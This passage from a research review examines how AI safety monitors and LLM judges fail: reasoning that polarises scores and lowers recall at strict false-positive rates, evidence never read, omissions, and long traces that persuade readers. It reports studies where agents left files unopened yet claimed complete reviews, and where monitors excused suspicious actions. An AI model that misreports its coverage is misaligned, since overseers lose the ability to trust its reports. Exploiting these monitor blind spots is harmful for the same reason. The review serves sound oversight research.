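| 3% | 2,997 | 55 | 32 |
| 5% | 4,995 | 63 | 46 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor raises about 999 false alarms whether reasoning is on or off, but it catches 40 of the 100 bad transcripts with reasoning off and about 14 with it on. Reviewers would read about 26 flagged transcripts for every bad one with reasoning off, and about 73 with it on. To catch 40 bad transcripts with reasoning on, the operator would have to accept a false-positive rate somewhere between 3% and 5%, which means at least three times as many false alarms.

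Chegini and colleagues report averages for 19 combinations of model and task. In all 19, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was lower with reasoning, by between 1 and 26 percentage points. The fine-tuned classifier had the largest gap.

Part of the safety classifier's accuracy gain from reasoning seems to come from the default threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, reasoning raised accuracy from 86.7% to 92.6%. But the classifier separated harmful prompts from harmless ones better without reasoning, with an AUROC of 97.2% compared with 94.5%. The default threshold of 0.5 suited its scores badly when it didn't reason, and an operator could have fixed that by moving the threshold.

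This doesn't explain the results for hallucination detection. Reasoning improved the smaller Lynx model's overall ranking of cases, raising its AUROC from 84.3% to 87.6%. Recall at a 5% false-positive rate also rose slightly, from 59.0% to 60.5%. But recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 46.5% to 35.4%, because reasoning made the ranking worse among the highest scores, which are the only ones that matter at a strict threshold.

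### How errors become as confident as correct verdicts

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarised scores. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier gave many cases moderate scores, between 0.3 and 0.7. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the scores for cases it got wrong.

As Na points out, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores don't lower it by themselves. If reasoning turned every 0.6 into 0.95 and every 0.7 into 0.99, the operator could raise the threshold and flag the same cases. Recall falls only if reasoning makes some harmless cases score higher than harmful ones.

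One of the Apple examples shows how this can happen. The team gave a safe prompt from ToxicChat to the general-purpose version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, without the safety training, and stopped its reasoning after each token to read its score. The model initially gave the prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, but this rose to 99% as the reasoning continued. If a harmful prompt had a final score of 95%, a threshold of 50% would have separated it from the safe prompt's initial score, but any threshold high enough to exclude the safe prompt's final score would also exclude the harmful prompt.

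The average score for wrongly flagged cases also climbed steadily during reasoning, in several models and both tasks. This average includes only harmless cases that the model ended up flagging, so any that started with a low score had to rise. But a score only had to pass 50% for the case to be flagged, and the averages approached 100%.

Reasoning can reduce false alarms at the default threshold but still lower recall at strict ones. Without reasoning, the general-purpose Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new errors, leaving 453. Yet average recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell slightly, from 31.8% to 29.5%, because the remaining errors were harder to exclude by raising the threshold.

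The most extreme case was the fine-tuned classifier on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. With reasoning, it caught 97.4% of harmful replies at the default threshold but none at a 1% false-positive rate, so more than 1% of the harmless replies must have scored at least as high as every harmful one. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at the 1% rate.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, offer an explanation for the confidence. Once a trace reaches a conclusion, the answer is highly predictable, whether or not it is right, so the probability of the answer token mainly measures agreement with the trace. In one of their examples, a model read a length in an image as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. It was wrong with and without reasoning, but more confident with it.

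Their experiments tested models that take both images and text on visual questions, not on monitoring. They also found that confidence was lower on average when traces were longer, which fits the evidence that models write more when they are unsure. The extra confidence therefore comes from writing out a conclusion, not from the amount of text. A monitor that reaches "unsafe" in three sentences could be just as overconfident as one that takes three pages.

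Althoubi reports a related effect in Qwen3-8B, using a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. A high probability on the answer token counted in the answer's favour when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. The reversal didn't occur in the 32-billion-parameter version, and a signal's weight in the formula doesn't show how that signal would behave alone. Still, an operator who switches on a monitor's reasoning can't assume that its confidence scores mean the same thing as before.

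### A narrower spread of possible scores

Earlier work had found a similar loss of information in judges that rate quality. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked four models to score replies from 1 to 9. A judge writes only one score, but it assigns a probability to all nine. The usual method takes the most likely score (the mode). The alternative is the average of all nine scores, weighted by probability (the mean).

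Suppose a judge assigns one reply a 60% probability of deserving a 7 and a 40% probability of deserving an 8, and splits another reply 60–40 between 7 and 6. The replies tie if they are compared by their most likely score, which is 7 for both, but the first ranks higher if they are compared by their mean scores, 7.4 and 6.6. If the judge writes an explanation before each score and then puts all its probability on 7 both times, the means are also equal and the slight preference for the first reply is lost.

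That preference is often correct. When Llama-3.1-8B scored replies without reasoning, the modes tied on 35% of pairs in one benchmark. The mean picked the better reply in 69% of those ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reasoning narrowed the spread of probabilities in every comparison Wang and colleagues report. When GPT-4o scored single replies on that benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale with a range of 1. When the team used the mean, scoring directly was more accurate than reasoning first in 30 of 40 combinations of model, scoring method and test set. Removing the reasoning from single-reply scoring raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. So most of the benefit of removing it came from the spread of probabilities, which an operator can't see by reading only the judge's text.

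The gain from scoring directly varied widely between models, from 0.6 points for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, to 10.6 for Prometheus-2-7B. But reasoning helped the smaller models when they had to pick the better of two replies rather than score them. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on this task fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark. The judges wrote only brief explanations, and the team measured their accuracy, so the study supports Apple's explanation more than its recall figures.

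### When reasoning helps at strict thresholds

Reasoning produced some large gains that don't show in Apple's averages. On CovidQA, a hallucination test with questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. DeepSeek-R1 and K2-Think made similar gains, reaching just under 80%.

Chegini and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B, when it reasoned, had a false-positive rate of only 2.4% on CovidQA at the default threshold. So few harmless cases scored high that a small increase in the threshold was enough to exclude most of them. The smaller Lynx model had a false-positive rate of 4.2% on the same test. Reasoning lowered Lynx's recall from 68.8% to 57.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, but raised it from 75.0% to 93.6% at a 3% rate.

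A reasoning monitor may work well until the operator allows fewer false alarms than the number of harmless cases the monitor confidently flags as harmful. Below that point, recall can drop steeply. A more accurate monitor would reach that point at a stricter limit, but limits in real use can be much stricter than a 1% false alarm rate. OpenAI's internal monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on at most about one conversation in 10,000.

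Reasoning also helped, on average, when the score was a confidence level that the model stated in words. The team asked QwQ-32B for a safety verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and compared that number with the probability of the verdict token in the same answers:

| Source of the score | Recall at 1% without reasoning | Recall at 1% with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
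| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Even with reasoning, stated confidence was slightly worse than the weaker of the two token-based results. Its recall was zero on five of nine tests without reasoning and on four of nine with it, probably because models state only a few round numbers. If 2% of harmless cases get the highest suspicion score, no threshold can flag only 1% of harmless cases. Many monitors report a suspicion score from 0 to 100, so operators should check how many harmless sessions share the top value.

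Prompts that demanded certainty recovered some of the loss. The team told models to answer "unsafe" only if their certainty met a set threshold, which ranged from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised recall from 21.5% to 40.1% for the reasoning version of QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction had less effect on the versions that didn't reason, but those versions still did better overall.

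### Averaging the two scores

The most successful remedy was to run the model both with and without reasoning and average the two scores. On CovidQA, this gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning.

Averaging probably works because a harmless case must score high both with and without reasoning to stay near the top. The safe ToxicChat prompt that went from 9% to 99% would average 54%. A harmful prompt that scored 70% without reasoning and 95% with it would average 82.5% and again rank above the safe one. For an operator who already runs a reasoning monitor, the second run adds little compute, since it reads the transcript once more but generates only a verdict token.

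In safety detection, though, averaging gave slightly higher mean recall at 1% than no reasoning for three of the five general-purpose models and lower recall for the other two. One of those two, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 36.1% without reasoning, 24.1% with it and 33.0% with the average. Averaging recovered most of what reasoning had lost for this model, but an operator who cared only about recall at 1% would have done better to leave reasoning off.

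Another option is to run the reasoning monitor several times and use the share of runs that flag the session as its score. Welch and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers was still a reliable guide to correctness when models reasoned, and often a better one. In Althoubi's tests, agreement among eight answers was also a good guide, though slightly better with reasoning off. But ten runs can produce only eleven different scores, from no flags to ten. If all ten runs flag more than 1% of harmless sessions, even the strictest threshold gives a false alarm rate above 1%. Stated confidence has the same problem, and ten runs take ten times the compute.

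### Evidence from newer models

The models Apple tested were small or mid-sized even by 2025 standards, and the best monitors of late 2026 are far more capable. Na's comparison, the newest at a strict threshold, also uses small models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the small label-only classifier caught 44.8% of harmful cases and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%, even though the classifier had about the same F1 as the reasoning guards. The gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the two models also have different architectures and Na doesn't report this measure for the matched pair that differed only in reasoning.

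Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices. They compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78.2% in relative terms, but lowered the AUROC of the models' confidence by 23.3%, meaning that their confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This suggests that the problem extends beyond safety classifiers, although ranking misconduct above harmless conduct is a different task.

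Larger models may gain enough accuracy to offset this. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests how well models classify astronomical events, reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model by 7 to 12 points. Among models that benefited, the stronger ones gained more. If reasoning removed nearly all of a strong monitor's false alarms, the result might resemble the one on CovidQA. But classifying astronomical events is very different from detecting misconduct, and in Apple's tests recall fell despite similar accuracy gains.

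Results from tasks closer to monitoring are mixed. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that Gemini, Claude and GPT judges all had lower F1 scores at detecting malicious prompts when they used reasoning. The team allowed Gemini and Claude only 1,024 tokens of reasoning and set GPT to low effort, so the result may not apply to a monitor at high effort.

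In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of AI behaviour, half of them misbehaviour. The version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason missed far less misbehaviour than the version that wasn't. Across all the models, however, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (r = −0.54). Asking monitors to quote evidence when they flagged something also led to fewer misses and many more false alarms on explicit safety violations. Yang, Hu and colleagues didn't hold the false-positive rate fixed, so the reasoning version of Qwen could have missed less just because it flagged cases more readily. None of these studies compared a frontier model's recall with reasoning on and off at the same low false-positive rate.

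## Reading all the evidence versus thinking longer about some of it

A monitor can miss misconduct because it never looked at the evidence, because it looked but didn't work out what the evidence meant, or because it noticed the problem and excused it. Longer reasoning is a natural remedy for the second failure, but it can't make up for a file the monitor never opens. If the monitor's standard for what counts as suspicious is too lax, longer reasoning may just produce more excuses.

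To test the third premise, that the monitor directs its computation at the relevant evidence, researchers need to log what the monitor reads or control what it can see.

### Files that reviewers never opened

Coverage is easiest to measure when the reviewer has tools, because a log shows everything it opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five large review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers planted one to four defects in each job. All the models ran at high reasoning effort. Every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) could hold all the files for any one job, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models left files unread.

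The team compared each agent's log with its final report in three steps:

1. They found the lines of text that appeared in only one file.
2. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output that a tool returned to the agent. Seeing the file's name was not enough.
3. They gave a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, the agent's report and the list of touched and untouched files. The judge decided whether the report claimed a full review, admitted a gap or left the gap unmentioned.

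This test is lenient because one line is enough for a whole file to count. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, either because it explicitly claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%).

In one run, Claude Fable 5 reviewed the security of a 100-file infrastructure configuration. It opened 78 of the files and read 48% of the unique lines, then reported, "I read all ~100 files across every stack." The only planted defect, a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off, was in one of the 22 files it never opened. In a more extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 looked at one of the 240 proofs and claimed to have read them all.

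Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Part of that gap could come from the jobs themselves, because those that are hard to cover may also contain defects that are hard to recognise. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. In 1,200 further runs, the team either required six models to hand parts of the review to subagents (additional agents directed by the main one) or forbade them to do so.

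| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

The researchers chose whether the agents delegated, so delegation itself must have produced the improvement. More complete reading probably accounts for much of it, although subagents also add computation and each can concentrate on a smaller job. With delegation, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but this doesn't by itself show that delegation made the agents less honest.

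Smyth and colleagues used only five jobs, which they built to make thorough reading demanding, so 67.9% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The agents were also reviewing code and documents rather than another agent's conduct. The team didn't vary reasoning effort, so agents at low effort might have read even less, as Anthropic's guidance on tool calls would suggest. But the study shows that high effort doesn't guarantee full coverage, and that a reviewer's claim to have read everything is poor evidence that it did. An operator can check such a claim against the tool log.

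### Evidence that never reaches the judge

A monitor without tools depends on what other software selects for it. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested this with collections of about 100 hours of video. A judge received a question and had to pick the better of two answers. The wrong details in the answers concerned things visible on screen, such as a colour or a gesture, so reading the speech transcript was not enough. No current model can take in 100 hours of video at once, so a search program picked 64 thirty-second clips and gave the judge two frames from each, along with the sound or a transcript of it.

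Islam and Song ran one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at four levels of reasoning:

| Reasoning level | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 364 | 51.7% |
| Low | 1,035 | 59.2% |
| Medium | 1,447 | 59.5% |
| High | 1,948 | 59.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. Raising the effort from minimal to low added about 47 correct answers across the 630 pairs. Raising it from low to high nearly doubled the output but added about three, which could easily be chance.

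The researchers conclude that the bottleneck was finding the evidence. They examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had got wrong. In about 61%, the search program never supplied the clip with the deciding evidence. In another 15%, it found the right clip, but neither of the two frames showed the deciding moment. So in about three quarters of these errors, the judge was never shown the deciding evidence. Errors of reasoning accounted for about 16%.

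That analysis covers the strongest judges, but the test of reasoning levels used Flash-Lite, one of the weaker ones. When Islam and Song sampled frames only from the two relevant segments, about an hour of video, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose only to 63.9%, while people agreed with the intended answer 93.0% of the time. Some deciding moments could still have fallen between frames, but Flash-Lite probably also misjudged a good deal of evidence in the frames it received. The plateau above low effort probably reflects both problems, which extra reasoning did not solve.

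The same limit applies to a monitor that receives excerpts or a summary of a long session. Software selects the material before the monitor starts reasoning, and a higher effort setting can't recover what the software left out.

### Evidence lost in a long transcript

Giving the monitor the complete transcript avoids that problem, but a line can be in front of a model and still have almost no influence on it. When a language model writes a token, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to each earlier token, and the model draws information from those tokens in proportion. The weights add up to 1, so the relevant token competes with all the others. If it scores m points higher than each of its T − 1 competitors, its weight is:

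weight = eᵐ / (eᵐ + T − 1)

With an advantage of 5 points, the relevant token gets 13% of the weight in a transcript of 1,000 tokens but only 0.15% in one of 100,000. This is a simplification, because real models have many layers of attention and the competing tokens have unequal scores. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the transcript's length to prevent this dilution. It also proves that reasoning tokens can't help much unless one of them first gives substantial weight to the relevant evidence.

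A reasoning trace might meet that condition by making the search more specific. If a monitor writes "check each outgoing network request", that may match the relevant line far better than a general question about whether anything is wrong. Two recent studies suggest something like this happens. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models count target items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. With reasoning, models stayed accurate up to larger counts, apparently because they retrieved the items one at a time. They still got worse as the passages grew, since small errors build up over many retrievals. For example, if each retrieval succeeds 98% of the time, 20 in a row succeed only 67% of the time.

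*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. Models had to find a sequence of words in a long text and reproduce it. All of them did much worse with little or no reasoning, and GPT-5.4's accuracy kept improving as its output grew. Wrong answers never had even the first word of the sequence right, which suggests that the models had failed to find it rather than copied it badly. This is good evidence that length and coverage can be related, since on a search task a longer trace can reflect more searching. However, extra output never brought accuracy on the harder versions of the task up to the level of the basic one.

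Reasoning can also make a model worse at retrieving information from its prompt. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models solved a mathematics problem and then had to retrieve a value from a dictionary in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 80.6% of the time when retrieval was the only task, but 40.7% of the time after it had solved the problem correctly by reasoning, even though the researchers had started the lookup for it. This is a small and fairly old model, and larger ones may do better. But a monitor that writes pages about one suspicion before returning to the transcript could have a similar difficulty.

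### Things that should be there and aren't

An agent can misbehave by not doing something, such as skipping a required backup or failing to ask for approval before deleting data. Every line in its log may be harmless, so a monitor could read the whole log carefully and find nothing wrong.

Language models do unusually badly on this kind of problem. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy, and asked which lines were missing from the copy. For comparison, it also asked three of the models to find foreign lines inserted into documents. On poems, all three scored an F1 of nearly 99.5% at finding inserted lines, but only 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding deleted ones.

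Fu and colleagues' explanation is that attention needs a token to attend to, and a gap has none. Consistent with this, putting a visible marker at each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average. Reasoning helped much less, raising average F1 from 63.6% to 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 66.9% to 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used about 8,000 extra tokens, nearly three times the length of the average document, and they suggest that models may have been writing the document out again to look for differences.

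These models date from early 2025 and had the original to compare with, but a monitor usually has no list of what a proper log would contain. In 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a similar situation in medicine. A judge read the transcript of a consultation and an AI-written note about it, and had to notice if the note left out something important, such as an allergy. The researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except that one lacked a particular fact. They measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gave the incomplete note a lower score, with ties counting as half. A judge that couldn't tell the two notes apart would score 0.5.

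Across eight basic designs, none of which used reasoning, judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flawed note contained an added or altered statement, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it lacked one. The researchers then gave several prompts a reasoning budget, leaving the wording unchanged, and tested them on 131 pairs with omissions:

| Method | No reasoning | High reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
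| Plain prompt, one score for the note | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Plain prompt plus a list of facts from the consultation | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Detailed prompt with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 0.786 | not tested |

More reasoning clearly helped with the plain prompt, where a medium budget gave an intermediate score of 0.641, but it barely helped with the detailed prompt. The best single-prompt judge had both the list of facts and the high reasoning budget. It scored 0.087 lower than the two-stage procedure and cost about three times as much per note as that procedure's checking stage.

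In the two-stage procedure, one model lists the important facts from the consultation without seeing the note. The judge then marks each fact as present in the note or absent from it. It answers a series of specific questions, such as "does the note record the penicillin allergy?", instead of "is anything missing?", which gives it nothing to search for. Having the list accounts for about a third of the improvement over the plain prompt, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. A judge that gives one overall score can still skim the list, whereas separate verdicts make it deal with each fact, at least formally.

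The comparison may make the two-stage procedure look better than it is, because the researchers built their test notes in much the same way, by listing facts and removing one. They respond that a cruder fact-by-fact method, with different prompts and a different model making the list, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician also agreed with the fact-by-fact approach in all ten disagreements the researchers selected for review. The physician was a co-author but didn't know which judge had produced which verdict.

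Longer reasoning can help a judge check all the evidence. An automated search for better prompts produced one that tells the judge to list the facts and check them all within a single response. Without a reasoning budget, the judge using this prompt flagged 10.3% of the incomplete notes and 9.6% of the complete ones, so it barely distinguished between them. With a high budget, it flagged 32.1% of the incomplete notes and only one of 47 complete ones. The judge needed the extra tokens to carry out the instruction. A long trace is therefore a better sign when it contains a verdict on each item than when it contains more discussion of the whole.

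On a larger set of notes, the same judge flagged 36.9% of the incomplete ones and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed most omissions. It did worst when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, catching 4 of 57 such omissions. In one example, a note's conclusion cited a finding that had been removed from the examination section. A monitor might make the same mistake if an agent's closing message mentioned tests that don't appear in the log.

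To use this approach, an operator could have one model list the steps the agent's instructions require, before it sees what the agent did, then have the monitor look for each step in the log. This would cover only omissions that someone could foresee from the instructions.

### Evidence read but not flagged

A reviewer can read all the evidence for a defect and still fail to recognise it. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which every line needed to identify them had appeared in a tool's output. They did not report the other 16.8%, even though they had read the evidence. To investigate, the team gave a model one of the faulty proofs by itself, and some runs certified it. In the reports from those runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

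Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the version on the page. If so, extra reasoning would help only when it made the model reread the exact wording. The model could instead reconstruct the familiar argument at greater length, which would look even more thorough.

In January 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published early tests of monitors, which included similar failures. The monitors read transcripts in which an agent had done something unrelated to its assigned task, and gave each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In one transcript, the agent solved a combinatorics problem in the middle of a machine learning exercise. GPT-4o, as the monitor, wrote a long review that described the agent's commands in general terms, such as file operations and typical data processing. It concluded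 that the agent had kept to its task, and it gave a score of 0.0. The review appeared to cover the whole session but didn't mention the combinatorics problem.

In another case, the agent's task was to get a secret out of another AI model by talking to it. GPT-4o did notice that the agent had run a program that looks for security weaknesses in Linux systems, but it reasoned that the program could be one more way to look for the secret and didn't flag it. METR found this kind of failure relatively common. Monitors often described the unrelated action correctly but didn't treat it as suspicious enough to flag.

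Stronger monitors made fewer such mistakes, and GPT-5 caught nearly all the more obvious cases. But it passed one session in which the agent kept returning to an irrelevant phrase in its notes, which METR thought a person would probably find suspicious. At high effort, GPT-5 called the note-taking "benign" and didn't mention that the agent kept returning to the phrase. It gave the session a score of 0.03, below the flagging threshold of 0.12. It also missed the case at medium effort.

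METR picked these examples, so they don't show how often each failure happens or whether longer reasoning makes excuses more likely. They do show why it helps to separate the standard a monitor applies from how much of the evidence it covers. When GPT-4o excused the security program, it had already found the evidence, so rereading the transcript would not have added anything. An instruction that agents may not run security tools without permission would have addressed the mistake directly. An audit of the monitor's written reviews can find excuses like this one, but finding an action that a review leaves out requires reading the transcript too.

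### When the transcript can't settle the question

Even a monitor that reads every line, reasons well and applies the right standard can fail if the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a fault sometimes makes a company's AI assistant give one customer another customer's delivery address. The transcript shows a customer asking for the address on file and the assistant stating a plausible one. It would look the same whether or not the address was right.

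Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states this limit as a theorem about balanced accuracy, which is the average of a monitor's recall and the share of harmless cases that it passes:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance between the transcripts of bad cases and harmless cases. It is 0 if both kinds of case produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. At 0, the best possible balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip.

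The proof is short. A monitor in effect picks out a set of transcripts to flag. Its recall is the probability that a bad case produces a transcript in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a harmless case does. TV is by definition the largest difference between those two probabilities for any possible set, so:

recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV

If 30% of the leaks show something obviously wrong, such as a blood type in place of an address, and the rest look exactly like harmless cases, TV is 0.3. A monitor allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless cases can then catch at most 31% of the leaks. The theorem applies to anything a monitor could compute from the transcript, so this limit holds however long the monitor reasons.

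Xu tested nine models on cases like the address example, built so that TV was exactly 0. Xu then tried to improve their results with a second run. In a real second run, the system handles the same request again after someone changes the other customer's data. If the answer also changes, it must have come from that data.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% |
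| One transcript, with instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% |
| Two real runs | 65.8% |
| Two real runs and an explicit rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

Imagining the second run didn't help, because the models couldn't know what it would have shown. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mainly because they tended to repeat the value they had already seen. A real second run gave them new evidence, though they needed the rule to use it well.

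For monitors that had only one run, balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns. This is expected, because the additional turns had nothing to do with the leak. With two runs and the rule, five of seven models held steady or improved as transcripts grew, but the other two lost up to 39 points. The added length seems to have made it harder for those two to use the evidence they had.

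Most real misconduct probably leaves some trace, but a monitor may miss it because it doesn't use the evidence it has. When every leak showed the wrong kind of value, so that TV was 1, a 20-line program got every case right, while the nine models averaged 60.9%. Xu retested seven of the models with an added instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind, which raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction made no difference when TV was 0.

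Long reasoning might have closed some of that gap without the hint. Xu limited the monitors to 40 tokens for a verdict, and to at most 140 when they also had to state an imagined result, so the experiments didn't test monitors that reason for pages. When TV is 0, the theorem rules out any benefit from longer reasoning, and the operator would have to give the monitor more evidence, for instance by repeating the request or letting it inspect the system's records.

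## Why long reasoning convinces its readers

An operator could find out whether a monitor checked a session carefully by redoing the check, but the monitor exists to save that work. Reading the monitor's trace, or having another model read it, is much quicker, and a long trace looks careful at first. Length is a reasonable clue that a person was careful, because a colleague who hands over ten pages on a case has probably spent hours on it, and few people would spend those hours writing filler. A model can write ten pages in minutes, whether or not it checked anything.

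People also rely on signs of effort when they judge quality. In a 2004 paper on this "effort heuristic", Justin Kruger and colleagues told participants how long it had taken to make a poem, a painting or a suit of armour. Participants rated the same work more highly when they believed it had taken longer, especially when its quality was hard to judge. Later attempts to replicate two of the experiments had mixed results, so the effect may be less reliable than it first seemed. Still, it could apply to a monitor's trace, because the quality of a trace is hard to judge.

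### Length bias and the preference for fuller answers

Readers can prefer longer answers without being biased, because longer answers often contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research which argued that this is the main reason longer replies win comparisons. A reader has a length bias if they rate an answer higher when it is made longer but its content stays the same.

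Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a test close to this definition. Five judges each compared 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score for each judge was:

bias = P(prefers the longer) − P(prefers the shorter)

A judge that always declared a tie would score 0, and one that always chose the longer answer would score 1.

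| Judge | Length bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude weren't just ignoring or avoiding length. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers comes from a net difference of six pairs, so it could be due to chance.

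Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). But they used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in content as well as length. If longer answers are usually fuller, even an unbiased judge should prefer them somewhat, so a correlation near zero is hard to interpret and doesn't rule out a bias when the content is equal.

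Layout had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers formatted in markdown to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of those pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A second model might therefore rate a monitor's trace highly because it has headings and a neat checklist, even if the trace is fairly short.

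Reasoning seems to make judges harder to sway with padding. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse reply in each pair, their 4B judge kept its original verdict 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it. On hard chat, though, padding changed more verdicts than any other distraction they tried, and the judge still changed 28% of its verdicts when it reasoned.

### Judges that see the answerer's reasoning

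A second reader usually sees the monitor's verdict together with its trace. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested a similar arrangement with factual questions. One model answered 500 questions and wrote out its reasoning. Judges then decided whether each answer was correct, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning.

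When Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, 178 were right and 322 were wrong. The results for Qwen3-8B as the judge were:

| | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | All answers passed | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 135 (76%) | 184 (57%) | 63.8% | 54.6% |
| Answer and reasoning | 176 (99%) | 292 (91%) | 93.6% | 41.2% |

The reasoning persuaded the judge to pass nearly every answer, and because most of the answers were wrong, its agreement with the truth fell. On school mathematics problems, where 95.8% of the answers were right, the same leniency raised its agreement from 81.6% to 95.6%. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so a second reader that accepted every "pass" verdict would also be right almost every time, but it would catch none of the monitor's misses.

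Stronger judges could sometimes use the reasoning as evidence. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, showing its reasoning to Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut Claude's pass rate from 43.0% to 18.8% and raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0%. But the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misled every judge. With the reasoning shown, the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o passed rose from 17% to 87%, and the share that Claude passed rose from 12% to 63%. A second reader might therefore be useful for checking a weak monitor, but much less useful for checking one about as capable as itself.

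These experiments compare some reasoning with none, so they don't show that longer reasoning is more persuasive than shorter reasoning. The judges also had to answer without writing any reasoning of their own, and writing some might have made them harder to persuade.

Tu and colleagues then altered the traces. They inserted four sentences of general knowledge at the start, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days", and later replaced them with false versions, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun every 100 days". The sentences were unrelated to the questions, and the answers stayed the same. About 45% of the answers were right, so an ideal judge would have passed about 45% every time.

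| Judge | Original reasoning | True sentences added | False sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

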